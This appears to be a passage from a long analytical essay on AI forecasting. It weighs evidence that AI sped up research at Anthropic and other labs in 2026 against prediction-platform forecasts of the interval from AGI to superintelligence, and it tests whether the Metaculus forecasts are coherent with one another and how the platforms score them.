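Figures for coding alone can therefore mislead. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies a large gain. If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, each researcher's total output more than doubles in every standard economic model Kwa tried, although some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was only 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. By the square-root rule, researchers who work 1.6 times as fast improve algorithms only about 1.3 times as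 fast.

### What forecasters have been asked

Metaculus has a series of questions based on the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027 and set off an intelligence explosion and an arms race between the United States and China. ChristianWilliams (2025) announced the series in June 2025 in *Forecast AI 2027*, and the scenario's team helped write the questions. Metaculus listed 16 of them in July 2026, covering AI capabilities, the race between the two countries, and government oversight. The capabilities questions are the most relevant to the interval, because a race or a new regulator could appear whether or not AI was speeding up research.

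Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* (2025) covers one of the scenario's first steps. It requires that, by January 2027, an AI agent can replace any human developer in all their technical work, including designing software architecture and monitoring systems. The rules exempt technical work specific to AI research, so the market could resolve YES even if AI could write any ordinary program but had hardly sped up the search for better algorithms. By July 2025, one M10 bet had moved the price from 39% to 45%, so the market was too thin for either price to be very informative.

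A second market, Manifold's *When will a Google AI system achieve an "Autonomy level 1"*, is directly about research. It uses criteria from a Metaculus question about two thresholds in Google's safety policy. A model meets the uplift threshold if it has substantially accelerated AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. It meets the autonomy threshold, which is the one this market covers, if it can fully automate AI research and development at a cost competitive with people who use AI tools. In October 2025, the market's prices implied an 11% chance that Google would report such a model before 2026, 37% before 2027, 55% before 2028 and 80% before the second half of 2030.

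The 11% looks far too high. Google had less than three months left, and earlier that year it had described Gemini 2.5 Pro as far from human performance on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks that covers only some of the skills needed. Traders had bet only M570 in total, so anyone who corrected the probability would have earned almost nothing.

The most carefully worded forecasts come from a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other questions, about a threefold acceleration in AI progress. The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. For example, a model that uses twice the computing power, with algorithms that need half as much for the same result, has four times the effective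 compute. To meet the threshold, effective compute had to grow by at least the same factor in a two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

The groups also made forecasts on the assumption that AI would outperform human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. The experts' result is odd because the argument for acceleration depends on AI being able to do a month of research unaided. Perhaps they thought scarce computing power would still limit progress, or eight people are too few for a stable median. However, the experts considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

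Most of the experts thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI, while the superforecasters were split. If the acceleration requires AGI, it happens after AGI arrives and shortens the interval, but if it can happen without AGI, much of it may be over before the interval begins.

### How fast was research going in 2026?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence of acceleration to compare with these forecasts, drawn from eleven weeks inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and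 October 2025, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

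Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate had been about 1.7 before it included several recent internal models. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.) Someone who saw only released models could have attributed the gains to one unusually good model. Some well-informed people had expected less, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

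Outsiders can't check the most important part of METR's case, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help competitors. Not being able to check it is a serious weakness, though it doesn't obviously bias the estimate in either direction. METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to publish its overall conclusions.

The progress multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, so it isn't 2 when overall progress doubles. If software and computing power used to contribute equally to progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gets the same range. But if AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, software would have sped up somewhat without it, and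 the multiplier is about 2 in both cases. This is well short of the 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from a superhuman coder.

Cotra then estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Squaring a software speedup of 2 to 3 gives a labour speedup of 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and maintaining the new pace takes more and more labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12. The agreement between these two figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation magnifies any error in METR's estimate. If software and computing power previously contributed equally to progress, an overall speedup of 1.3 implies that researchers work only about 2.6 times as fast, and an overall speedup of 3 implies 25 times. The 2.6 figure fits Kwa's "more than doubled" quite well.

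OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, instead estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing code for inference, the process of running a finished model. Some researchers used $23,000 worth of AI a day.

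A success rate of 46% can't be converted directly into a speedup. If those tasks made up a researcher's whole job and failures added no work, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of about 1.9. But people have to check the agents' work and redo the failed tasks, and the tasks don't include deciding which research is worth doing. An agent that fails may still produce something useful, though. The doubling since March shows that agents improved quickly, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI's research accelerated.

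Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speedup in its own AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements can be true if ideas are getting harder to find, because the company may then need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady.

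The three companies may also really differ, since they use AI in different ways and started from different rates of progress. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, which suggests either that Anthropic had sped up more than its competitors or that the index measures its models differently. For the second possibility, METR considered that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Measurement is also becoming harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find this in METR's tests of public models, and Anthropic's benchmarks increasingly leave little room for higher scores.

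### When is a speedup official?

Small differences in measurement can decide a forecasting question that depends on a company's own report. Anthropic said publicly in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and admitted that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

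Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2, although the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than progress it had observed.

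A forecaster could have predicted the research perfectly and still been wrong by several months about the timing of such an announcement. The Google questions on Metaculus and Manifold have the same problem because they resolve according to what Google reports. The pilot survey avoided it by leaving the judgement to a hypothetical panel of experts, but its forecasts can't be scored unless someone convenes a real panel.

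### What a speedup before AGI does to the interval

The time to AGI is roughly the human-only research still needed to reach it, divided by the average multiplier until then. The interval from AGI to superintelligence is the research needed after AGI, divided by the average multiplier after AGI. A speedup in 2026 therefore directly affects when AGI arrives, but it affects the interval only if it lasts beyond AGI. It can also change forecasts of the interval if forecasters use it to estimate the later multiplier.

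Suppose that AGI is four years of human-only research away and superintelligence another ten. A forecaster who expects no help from AI before AGI, and a multiplier of 5 afterwards, predicts AGI in four years and an interval of two. The forecaster then learns that the multiplier is already 2:

- If the multiplier stays at 2 until AGI and still averages 5 afterwards, AGI arrives in two years instead of four, but the interval is still two years.
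- If the news also persuades the forecaster that the multiplier will average 10 after AGI, the interval falls to one year as well.
- If AI speeds up only the easy parts of research, and the multiplier stays at 2 even after AGI, the interval rises to five years.

A speedup could also shorten the interval without making AGI arrive much earlier. This might happen if AGI still required something that AI research can't speed up, such as robots that can do physical work, while the software for superintelligence advanced.

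Hardware can have the opposite effect. If AGI arrives in 2028 instead of 2030, companies will have had two fewer years to build chips and power stations. The first AGI would have less computing power for experiments, and superintelligence might take longer to follow. In the extreme case, superintelligence needs data centres that won't open until 2032, so bringing AGI forward by two years lengthens the interval by two years. This is probably too rigid, because better algorithms can make up for missing chips, but reaching AGI sooner doesn't guarantee a faster takeoff.

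Most forecasts based on METR's findings assume that the acceleration will continue to build on itself. Cotra warns that if it does, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, by about November 2027. In October 2026, before METR published its assessment, the Metaculus median for weak AGI was September 2027. If both dates were right, the interval would be about two months, far below the interval question's lower quartile of 8.45 months. Mowshowitz quotes a less extreme projection by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that the company's research will be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. METR's February 2026 model had put 99% automation around 2032, using assumptions that METR described as conservative.

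One doubling is too little evidence to choose between these projections. If progress now runs at twice its old pace, and the next doubling requires two years' worth of progress at the old pace, that doubling will take one year. If every later doubling requires the same amount of progress, the following ones will take six months, then three, and progress will become explosive within two years. If each requires twice as much as the one before, every doubling will take a year. If each requires four times as much, the following ones will take two years, then four. The three cases are identical for the first year but lead to very different intervals.

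*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which makes an early slowdown less likely. But METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and AI may speed up work whose results are easy to check long before it can choose good research directions. In that case, the measured acceleration is stronger evidence for an early AGI than for a short interval between AGI and superintelligence.

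## Are the interval forecasts coherent with the platforms' AGI dates?

Metaculus' forecast of the interval from AGI to superintelligence looks too short to fit the site's own AGI dates. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent* compares a gap of 57 months between weak AGI and general AI with a forecast interval of about 26 months. Some time earlier, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum had noticed a much larger mismatch. At that point, Metaculus forecast general AI for 2038, eleven years after weak AGI, but superintelligence only about ten months after the first AGI.

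This looks impossible because a superintelligent AI should be able to do everything a general AI can. If superintelligence arrives 26 months after weak AGI, general AI must exist by then too, so it can't still be two and a half years away.

The mismatch was smaller in the second half of 2026 but persisted. Metaculus displayed medians of 3 September 2027 for weak AGI, 8 November 2030 for general AI and 28.1 months for the interval. Adding 28.1 months to the date for weak AGI gives early January 2030, ten months before the date for general AI. The table compares the forecasts on four occasions, in months.

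| Forecasts from | Weak AGI to general AI | Interval | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Forum comment | about 132 | about 10 | about 122 |
| LessWrong post | 57 | 25.8 | 31 |
| October 2025 | 68 | 32.8 | 35 |
| Second half of 2026 | 38 | 28.1 | 10 |

The October 2025 row uses the forecasts on Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and on the questions listed beside it.

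The mismatch shrank in 2026 mostly because the forecast date for general AI moved earlier. In June, the median was February 2033. Earlier that year, Metaculus showed 23 June 2028 for weak AGI, about 56 months sooner. The general AI date then moved 27 months earlier, and the weak AGI date moved about ten months earlier. A mismatch of ten months is small compared with changes of that size.

### What can the medians prove?

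Forecasts are coherent if one person could hold all of them without contradiction. Let W be the date of weak AGI, G the date of general AI, and D the interval from weak AGI to superintelligent AI, which therefore arrives at W + D. If superintelligent AI can do everything general AI can, W + D is never earlier than G, so the probability of superintelligent AI by any given date must not exceed the probability of general AI by that date.

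For any date *a* and length of time *b*, the forecasts for W and D limit the probability of superintelligent AI, however W and D are related.

- If weak AGI arrives by *a* and the interval is no longer than *b*, superintelligent AI arrives by *a* + *b*. The probability that two things both happen is at least the sum of their probabilities minus 1.
- If superintelligent AI arrives by *a* + *b*, then either weak AGI arrived by *a* or the interval was no longer than *b*, because otherwise the total would be too long. The probability that at least one of two things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

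Together, these give:

P(W ≤ a) + P(D ≤ b) − 1 ≤ P(W + D ≤ a + b) ≤ P(W ≤ a) + P(D ≤ b)

Let *a* and *b* be the two medians. Each probability is 0.5, so the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 1. The medians alone therefore don't constrain the chance of superintelligent AI by January 2030, and any three medians are consistent with each other.

Even the eleven-year gap passes this test, because a strange but consistent view could produce it. Someone might think that weak AGI will either come before 2027 and lead to nothing more advanced for decades, or come after 2038 and lead to superintelligence within months. If they thought the two equally likely, they could give medians of 2027 for weak AGI, 2038 for general AI and ten months for the interval.

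The complaint depends on a stronger premise, that superintelligent AI has at least a 50% chance of arriving by the sum of the two medians. This would be true if an earlier weak AGI always meant a shorter interval, because both waits would then be below their medians in the same half of cases. If W and D were independent, both would be below their medians only a quarter of the time, so the chance would be guaranteed only to be at least 25%. Subtracting one median from another, as the LessWrong post did, amounts to assuming that the two waits are perfectly correlated. A commenter's reply that medians do not subtract was therefore enough to answer the post as written.

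### What do the quartiles add?

Quartiles give the limits more force. The forecasts from the second half of 2026 were:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak AGI** | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |
| **Interval** | 8.45 months | 28.1 months | 117 months |
| **General AI** | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 |

If *a* and *b* are the two upper quartiles, the lower limit is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1, or 50%. Superintelligent AI therefore has at least an even chance of arriving by August 2039, which is 117 months after 1 November 2029. If they are the two lower quartiles, the upper limit is 0.25 + 0.25, also 50%, so superintelligent AI has at most an even chance of arriving by early June 2027. The median arrival date must lie between those dates, a range of twelve years. Using the interval quartiles that Metaculus displayed in July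 2025 (8.15 and 120 months) would change the range only slightly, to between late May 2027 and November 2039.

The early end of this range is too generous. The question for weak AGI was still open in July 2026, so the interval hadn't started. Superintelligent AI must arrive at least D after that, which means that its median can't be earlier than 28.1 months after July 2026, in November 2028. (A forecaster could avoid this conclusion by expecting Metaculus to decide later that an existing system had already met the criteria.)

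The median for general AI is well inside the remaining range. Other combinations of quartiles don't produce a contradiction either, so the 2026 forecasts are consistent with one another. For example, the upper quartile for weak AGI and the median interval imply at least a 25% chance of superintelligent AI by March 2032, which is compatible with the more than 50% chance that forecasters gave general AI by then.

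### What if the two waits are independent?

A range of a decade isn't very useful, and most of it is possible only if W and D are related in odd ways. A natural starting point is to assume that they are independent, so that learning the date of weak AGI wouldn't change the forecast of the interval. The median date for superintelligent AI can then be calculated from the two curves in four steps.

1. Fit a lognormal curve to the interval. With the 2026 quartiles, its median is 28.1 months and its σ is ln(117 / 8.45) / 1.35, or about 1.95.
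2. Fit a curve to the wait for weak AGI, counted from 1 July 2026. Its quartiles are 2.8, 14.1 and 40 months. These are lopsided even on a logarithmic scale, so use a different σ on each side of the median.
3. Cut the curve for weak AGI into eight equally likely slices, and represent each slice by its midpoint.
4. Choose a target date. For each slice, find the probability that the interval is short enough for superintelligent AI to arrive by then, and average the eight results.

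For a target date of 1 January 2032, the calculation is:

| Weak AGI arrives around | Months left | Chance that the interval is short enough |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 66 | 67% |
| August 2026 | 64 | 66% |
| November 2026 | 62 | 66% |
| April 2027 | 56 | 64% |
| End of 2027 | 48 | 61% |
| January 2029 | 36 | 55% |
| February 2031 | 10 | 30% |
| Early 2039 | none | 0% |

The average is 51%, so the median is close to the target date. Using thinner slices puts the median in December 2031, about thirteen months after the median for general AI. This result depends somewhat on how the curves are interpolated between the quartiles, so it is only precise enough to support "around 2032".

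The sum of the medians was January 2030, almost two years earlier. The difference comes from the long tails. In the last two slices, weak AGI arrives so late that superintelligence usually comes late even if the interval is short. In the first few slices, the interval still has a one in three chance of lasting more than five years.

In July 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 2 May 2027, with quartiles of 28 December 2025 and 9 May 2030. Combining this with that month's interval forecast, as before, puts superintelligent AI around March 2032. In June 2025, the median in Manifold's markets on the date of superintelligence was mid-2034. Manifold's definition is stricter, so its date should be later, and the two platforms agree about as well as could be expected.

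### How does correlation change the result?

W and D are probably not independent. The table shows the probability of superintelligent AI by each quartile date of the 2026 forecast for general AI, using the same curves but three different relationships between W and D.

| | General AI | Early weak AGI always means a short interval | Independent | Early weak AGI always means a long interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
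| By 26 March 2028 | 25% | 37% | 21% | 0% |
| By 8 November 2030 | 50% | 55% | 44% | 37% |
| By October 2036 | 75% | 72% | 67% | 69% |
| Median | November 2030 | January 2030 | December 2031 | March 2032 |

A column is coherent only if it is never higher than the general AI column. The independent and negatively correlated forecasts meet this condition, but the perfectly correlated forecast violates it at the first two dates. The median is only slightly later under negative correlation than under independence. Less regular relationships between W and D could put the median anywhere from November 2028 to early 2037.

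The forecasts are coherent if the two waits are unrelated or weakly related, but not if they have a strong positive correlation. One way to test this is to join the two curves with a Gaussian copula, a standard formula that gives two fixed distributions any chosen correlation from −1 to 1. At a correlation of roughly 0.3, superintelligent AI becomes more likely than general AI to arrive by March 2028. At about 0.55, it also becomes more likely to arrive by November 2030.

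The wait for weak AGI is probably positively correlated with the interval that follows it. Someone who thinks current methods are close to general intelligence will tend to expect both an early weak AGI and a short interval, while someone who thinks the methods are missing something important will tend to expect two long waits. The community prediction combines their forecasts, so their disagreement creates a correlation even if each forecaster considers the two waits independent.

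Other considerations lower the correlation. If AGI came early, companies would have had less time to build the hardware for the next step. Late recognition of weak AGI has a more direct effect, because it makes W later and D shorter by the same amount. Uncertainty about this delay is by itself a reason for a forecaster to give W and D a negative correlation.

A modest positive correlation seems most likely, because forecasters differ so much in outlook. If the correlation is above 0.3, the 2026 forecasts are still mildly inconsistent, mainly in the probabilities for the next two years, but far less so than they appear from the medians.

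### How little time is left after general AI?

If superintelligent AI never comes before general AI, the chance that the world is between the two milestones on a given date is the probability of general AI by that date minus the probability of superintelligent AI by that date. Under independence, this chance is 4% in March 2028, 6% in November 2030 and 8% in October 2036. Adding up these chances over the ten years to October 2036 gives an average of about seven months spent between the milestones in that period.

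By contrast, there is about a 36% chance that the world will be between weak AGI and superintelligent AI in November 2030. Anyone who accepts all three forecasts and treats the two waits as independent must therefore expect most of the interval to be over before general AI arrives. Under those assumptions, an AI that has just built a model car and passed a two-hour Turing test would usually be close to matching the best people at everything.

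This is plausible if robotics is the last obstacle to general AI, because an AI might already be superhuman at intellectual work by the time it can build the car, leaving only a short final step. It is also plausible if general AI sets off very rapid self-improvement. But if a forecaster expects general AI to be roughly a competent office worker with a robot arm, and expects several more years of progress after that, they can't accept both the community's dates for general AI and its interval without also assuming a negative correlation.

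The late October 2025 forecasts left even less room. Metaculus displayed quartiles of April 2026 and May 2031 for weak AGI, and of 9.46 and 135 months for the interval. If the weak AGI date and the interval are independent, these forecasts imply a 25% chance of superintelligent AI by the lower quartile for general AI (October 2028), 51% by its median (June 2033) and 75% by its upper quartile (June 2045). The two milestones therefore had almost exactly the same distribution. If superintelligent AI can't come first, it would have had to arrive at almost the same time as general AI in every possible future. Any positive correlation between the weak AGI date and the interval would have made the forecasts incoherent.

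The eleven-year gap was probably worse. Nobody in the discussion gave quartiles, but if the interval forecast was as wide relative to its median as the one from 2026, its upper quartile was about three and a half years. Forecasters very likely gave weak AGI more than a two in three chance of arriving by mid-2034, since their median was 2027. If the length of the interval was independent of when weak AGI arrived, these forecasts implied more than a 50% chance of superintelligence by the start of 2038 (since ⅔ × ¾ = ½). Long tails can account for the ten-month mismatch in 2026, but the older mismatches need some other explanation as well.

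### Different people answered each question

In the second half of 2026, about 1,800 people had forecast the date of weak AGI and 1,900 the date of general AI, but only 357 had forecast the interval. At most about a fifth of the weak AGI forecasters could therefore have also forecast the interval. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that the groups might have different ideas about AI and some people might not know about the other questions.

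This can create a mismatch of any size, even if every forecaster is coherent. Suppose four of ten forecasters expect weak AGI in 2027, general AI in 2028 and superintelligent AI in 2029. The other six expect weak AGI in 2028, general AI in 2034 and superintelligent AI in 2040. The medians for all ten are 2028 for weak AGI and 2034 for general AI. If only the first four answer the interval question, its median is two years. Adding that to 2028 gives an implied date of 2030 for superintelligent AI, four years before general AI. If all ten answer, the median interval is twelve years and the mismatch disappears.

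People who look for a question about superintelligence may well be more inclined to expect a fast takeoff. That would shorten the interval forecast, which could help explain the complaint. Nobody seems to have published evidence that they are, though, and the opposite is possible, because sceptics also enjoy forecasting on questions they think other people have got wrong.

### Some forecasts are old

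Another commenter pointed out that forecasters forget to update their forecasts. Metaculus acknowledges the problem in *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*, which introduces a button for resubmitting an old forecast unchanged. The button makes forecasts easier to maintain, but it also lets forecasters resubmit them without reconsidering them, and Metaculus then treats the resubmitted forecasts as new when it weights forecasts by age.

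Forecasts of when an event will happen need updating as time passes, even without news. In July 2025, the community forecast put a quarter of its probability for weak AGI before 28 December 2025. When that day passed without a weak AGI, anyone who had submitted the community's curve as their own forecast should have discarded that quarter and scaled up the rest. This alone would have moved the median from May 2027 to about May 2028. Leaving the curve unchanged would have kept a quarter of the probability on past dates. The July 2025 forecast already showed this on a small scale, giving a 0.1% chance that the first weak AGI had arrived before March 2020.

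An interval forecast doesn't expire in this way, because the interval hasn't started. If people neglect all the questions equally, the date for weak AGI will be too early while the interval stays the same, so adding the two will give a date that is too early. But the date for general AI will also be too early, which partly hides the problem.

Metaculus' formula gives newer forecasts more weight. On a question with 1,800 forecasts, the newest 400 would hold over 99% of the weight, so hundreds of abandoned forecasts do little harm to the date questions as long as a few hundred people stay active. Old forecasts could affect the interval question more, because only 25 people joined it between October 2025 and the second half of 2026. If none of the earlier 332 had updated by then, their forecasts would still have held about half the weight.

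Uneven updating probably explains some of the mismatch at any given moment. When news about AI breaks, forecasters are likely to revise their forecasts on the famous date questions first. The median date for general AI moved from June 2036 to July 2043 between July and September 2022. After a jump like that, the gap between two date forecasts is likely to differ from an interval forecast that few people have revised, even if no one is confused.

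### Nobody profits from correcting it

The first reply to the LessWrong post suggested there might be unexploited arbitrage, meaning a chance to make a safe profit from inconsistent prices. But Metaculus has no prices, because nobody trades there. Someone who notices a mismatch can enter better forecasts and hope for a better score, but each person's forecast counts only once per question, however confident they are, and the scores may be decades away.

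Metaculus doesn't force its forecasts to agree either. Its question groups put related questions on one page so that people can see when their answers conflict. But even when only one outcome in a group can occur, the community's probabilities "are not constrained to sum to 100%". The questions on weak AGI, general AI and the interval are separate, so a forecaster can answer one without seeing the others. When the Effective Altruism Forum user raised the eleven-year gap, someone replied that people had pointed out the inconsistency at least twice before and that it still hadn't gone away.

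The lack of arbitrage explains why a mismatch can last, but not how it started. It also matters less than it seems to, because the quartiles from 2026 can be combined coherently in at least one way. No set of bets at those probabilities could therefore guarantee a profit, and even a perfect market could have displayed these medians. A trader could bet that the two waits are closely correlated, and that the forecast interval is therefore too short, but that would be an ordinary risky bet.

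### Could superintelligent AI come before general AI?

All of these tests assume that superintelligent AI can't come before general AI. This is true of what the systems can do, but it may not be true of the dates Metaculus would record. General AI has to be tested and publicly announced, while superintelligent AI, going by the title of the interval question, only has to be created. If a company built a superintelligent AI in January and nobody tested whether it could assemble a model car until December, the recorded date for general AI would be eleven months after the one for superintelligent AI.

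The requirement for a single system could cause a further delay. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies the Metaculus criteria, defines the AI as "a single unified software system" that meets every criterion. A superintelligent AI may instead design separate systems for separate tasks, such as a specialised robot controller for the model car. It would still satisfy the definition of superintelligent AI, but a strict judge might not accept it as general AI.

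Robotics could also reverse the order if a design for a robot is enough to count as superintelligent AI, since the general AI question would still require suitable hardware. If a working robot footballer is necessary, robotics probably delays superintelligent AI more than general AI, because playing professional football is much harder than assembling a model Ferrari.

A ten-month delay in running or announcing the tests is easy to imagine, and it would remove the 2026 mismatch even if the two waits were perfectly correlated. The 31 months in the LessWrong post are less plausible, although a company might not bother with a Turing test if its AI were already winning Nobel prizes. Ten years is far too long. If a superintelligent AI could learn any human task within a week, someone would surely have had it assemble a model car by then.

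Long tails and a loose relationship between the waits can therefore be enough alone to explain the newest forecasts. Explaining the October 2025 forecasts requires only a small delay in testing general AI or a slight negative correlation. The best candidate explanation for the eleven-year gap is that different groups of forecasters answered the questions, since none of the other explanations can easily produce a mismatch that large. The ten-month figure may also have come from the oracle question, which has an easier end point.

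### What data would settle it?

Metaculus could test several of these explanations with records it presumably already has. The most useful would be the individual forecasts of everyone who has answered all three questions. If the mismatch disappears when only their forecasts are counted, it came from different people answering different questions. If it remains, Metaculus could check each person's curves against the limits above and count how many people have contradicted themselves. It could also test whether old forecasts are responsible by excluding those made more than three months ago.

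Average dates would also be more informative than medians, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, however the parts are correlated. The average interval must therefore be at least as long as the average gap between weak AGI and general AI. In July 2025, the average interval was at least 97 months. In the 2026 forecasts, weak AGI and general AI were 18 months apart at the lower quartile, 38 at the median and 83 at the upper quartile. The forecasts would probably pass this test, but the latest quarter of each curve could change the answer, because a small chance of a date as late as 2150 has a large effect on an average.

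Past forecasts don't show how each forecaster thinks W and D are related, because forecasters haven't been asked. Metaculus could find out with conditional questions, asking for the length of the interval if weak AGI arrives before 2028 and again if it doesn't. Answers of 15 and 50 months, respectively, would imply a strong positive correlation and a real inconsistency with the dates for general AI. If the two answers were about the same, independence would be a reasonable assumption. If forecasters expected a longer interval after an early weak AGI, the forecasts would be even easier to reconcile.

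The platforms could add a yes/no question about the order of the milestones: "Will superintelligent AI exist before the general AI question resolves?" If forecasters gave this a 2% chance, robotics and delays in testing could explain very little of the apparent incoherence. If they gave it 30%, the original complaint would lose its main premise, that superintelligence cannot come first.

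## Can these forecasts be scored, and how far can they be trusted?

Nobody has received a score on either Metaculus interval question, because weak AGI hasn't officially arrived. Even after it does, Metaculus can score the forecasts only once superintelligence exists or the interval exceeds the question's maximum. If weak AGI came in 2028 and superintelligent AI never followed, forecasters who had expected "never" would have to wait until 2078 to be scored on the superintelligent-AI question.

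These forecasts might never be scored. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, nobody gets a score if the site annuls a question or resolves it as ambiguous. This happened to a question about when a fusion reactor would reach ignition, because researchers define ignition in different ways. It could happen here too if people dispute when weak AGI began.

### How Metaculus scores a forecast

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calls this a proper score, meaning that people get the best average result by entering what they believe. The log score penalizes overconfidence heavily. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the score if the forecaster is right and subtracts 2.3 if not.

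On an interval question, the score depends on the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true length. A forecast gets no credit for being close, so a very narrow curve around 24 months does about as badly if the answer is 40 months as if it is 400. Metaculus compares the height with that of a flat curve (the Baseline score) or with other forecasters' curves (the Peer score). The best and worst scores it publishes imply that doubling the height at the true length adds about 35 points.

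Metaculus then averages the score over the whole period from the question's opening to its scheduled close, counting any time before a person's first forecast or after an early resolution as zero. For the superintelligent-AI question, that period is 128 years. If someone doubles the height of their curve at the right answer in January 2027, and the question resolves in January 2031, the improvement counts for four years out of 128 and adds 1.1 points, compared with 35 on a question that ran for only those four years.

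The zeros stop people from gaming questions such as "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", where only a yes can come early. Without them, people could enter nearly 100% at first and lower it later. Metaculus averages scores over time to reward people for keeping their forecasts current, but that reward almost disappears on a question that lasts 128 years.

Forecasters who never update have an incentive to overstate the probability of a long interval, though probably few of them work this out. Suppose weak AGI is certain to arrive in January 2028, and a forecaster thinks the interval is equally likely to be one year or ten. A forecast entered in January 2027 and then left alone counts for two years if the interval is short and eleven if it is long. The forecaster would get the best average score by giving the short interval only 15% (2/13) instead of 50%. Someone who planned to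 update later would do best by entering 50%.

Medals take even longer. Under the rules in Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, each question stays in one fixed period even if it closes early. Otherwise, optimists would rank too high while only the early successes had resolved. Even a perfect forecast on the superintelligent-AI question can't count toward a medal until the end of 2149, and the oracle question closes fifty years after that. Forecasters' main reasons to update are therefore curiosity and a wish to improve the number that other people quote.

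### Why prices on distant events go wrong

Traders can profit from correcting a market price, but only by tying up money. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gives the example of a contract that costs $0.50 and pays $1 if an event happens. A trader who puts the probability at 60% expects to make $0.10, or 20%. That is an excellent return if the contract pays tomorrow, but over five years a bond yielding 4% a year would return about 22% with much less risk.

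The bond returns 48% over ten years, so a trader needs to expect at least that much from a ten-year contract. The table shows how extreme the trader's beliefs must be before either side of the contract is a better investment than the bond.

| Price of YES | Buy YES if you think the probability is above | Buy NO if you think it is below |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 30% | never |
| $0.50 | 74% | 26% |
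| $0.80 | never | 70% |

When a YES share trades at $0.20, a NO share costs $0.80 and can return only 25%, so even a trader who is certain that the event won't happen should buy the bond instead. Nobody has a reason to push the price down, so low prices tend to be too high and, for the same reason, high prices tend to be too low. Page and Clemen (2013) found this pattern in more than 500,000 transactions on the exchange Intrade. Prices were fairly accurate close to the deadline but biased towards 50% when the deadline was further away.

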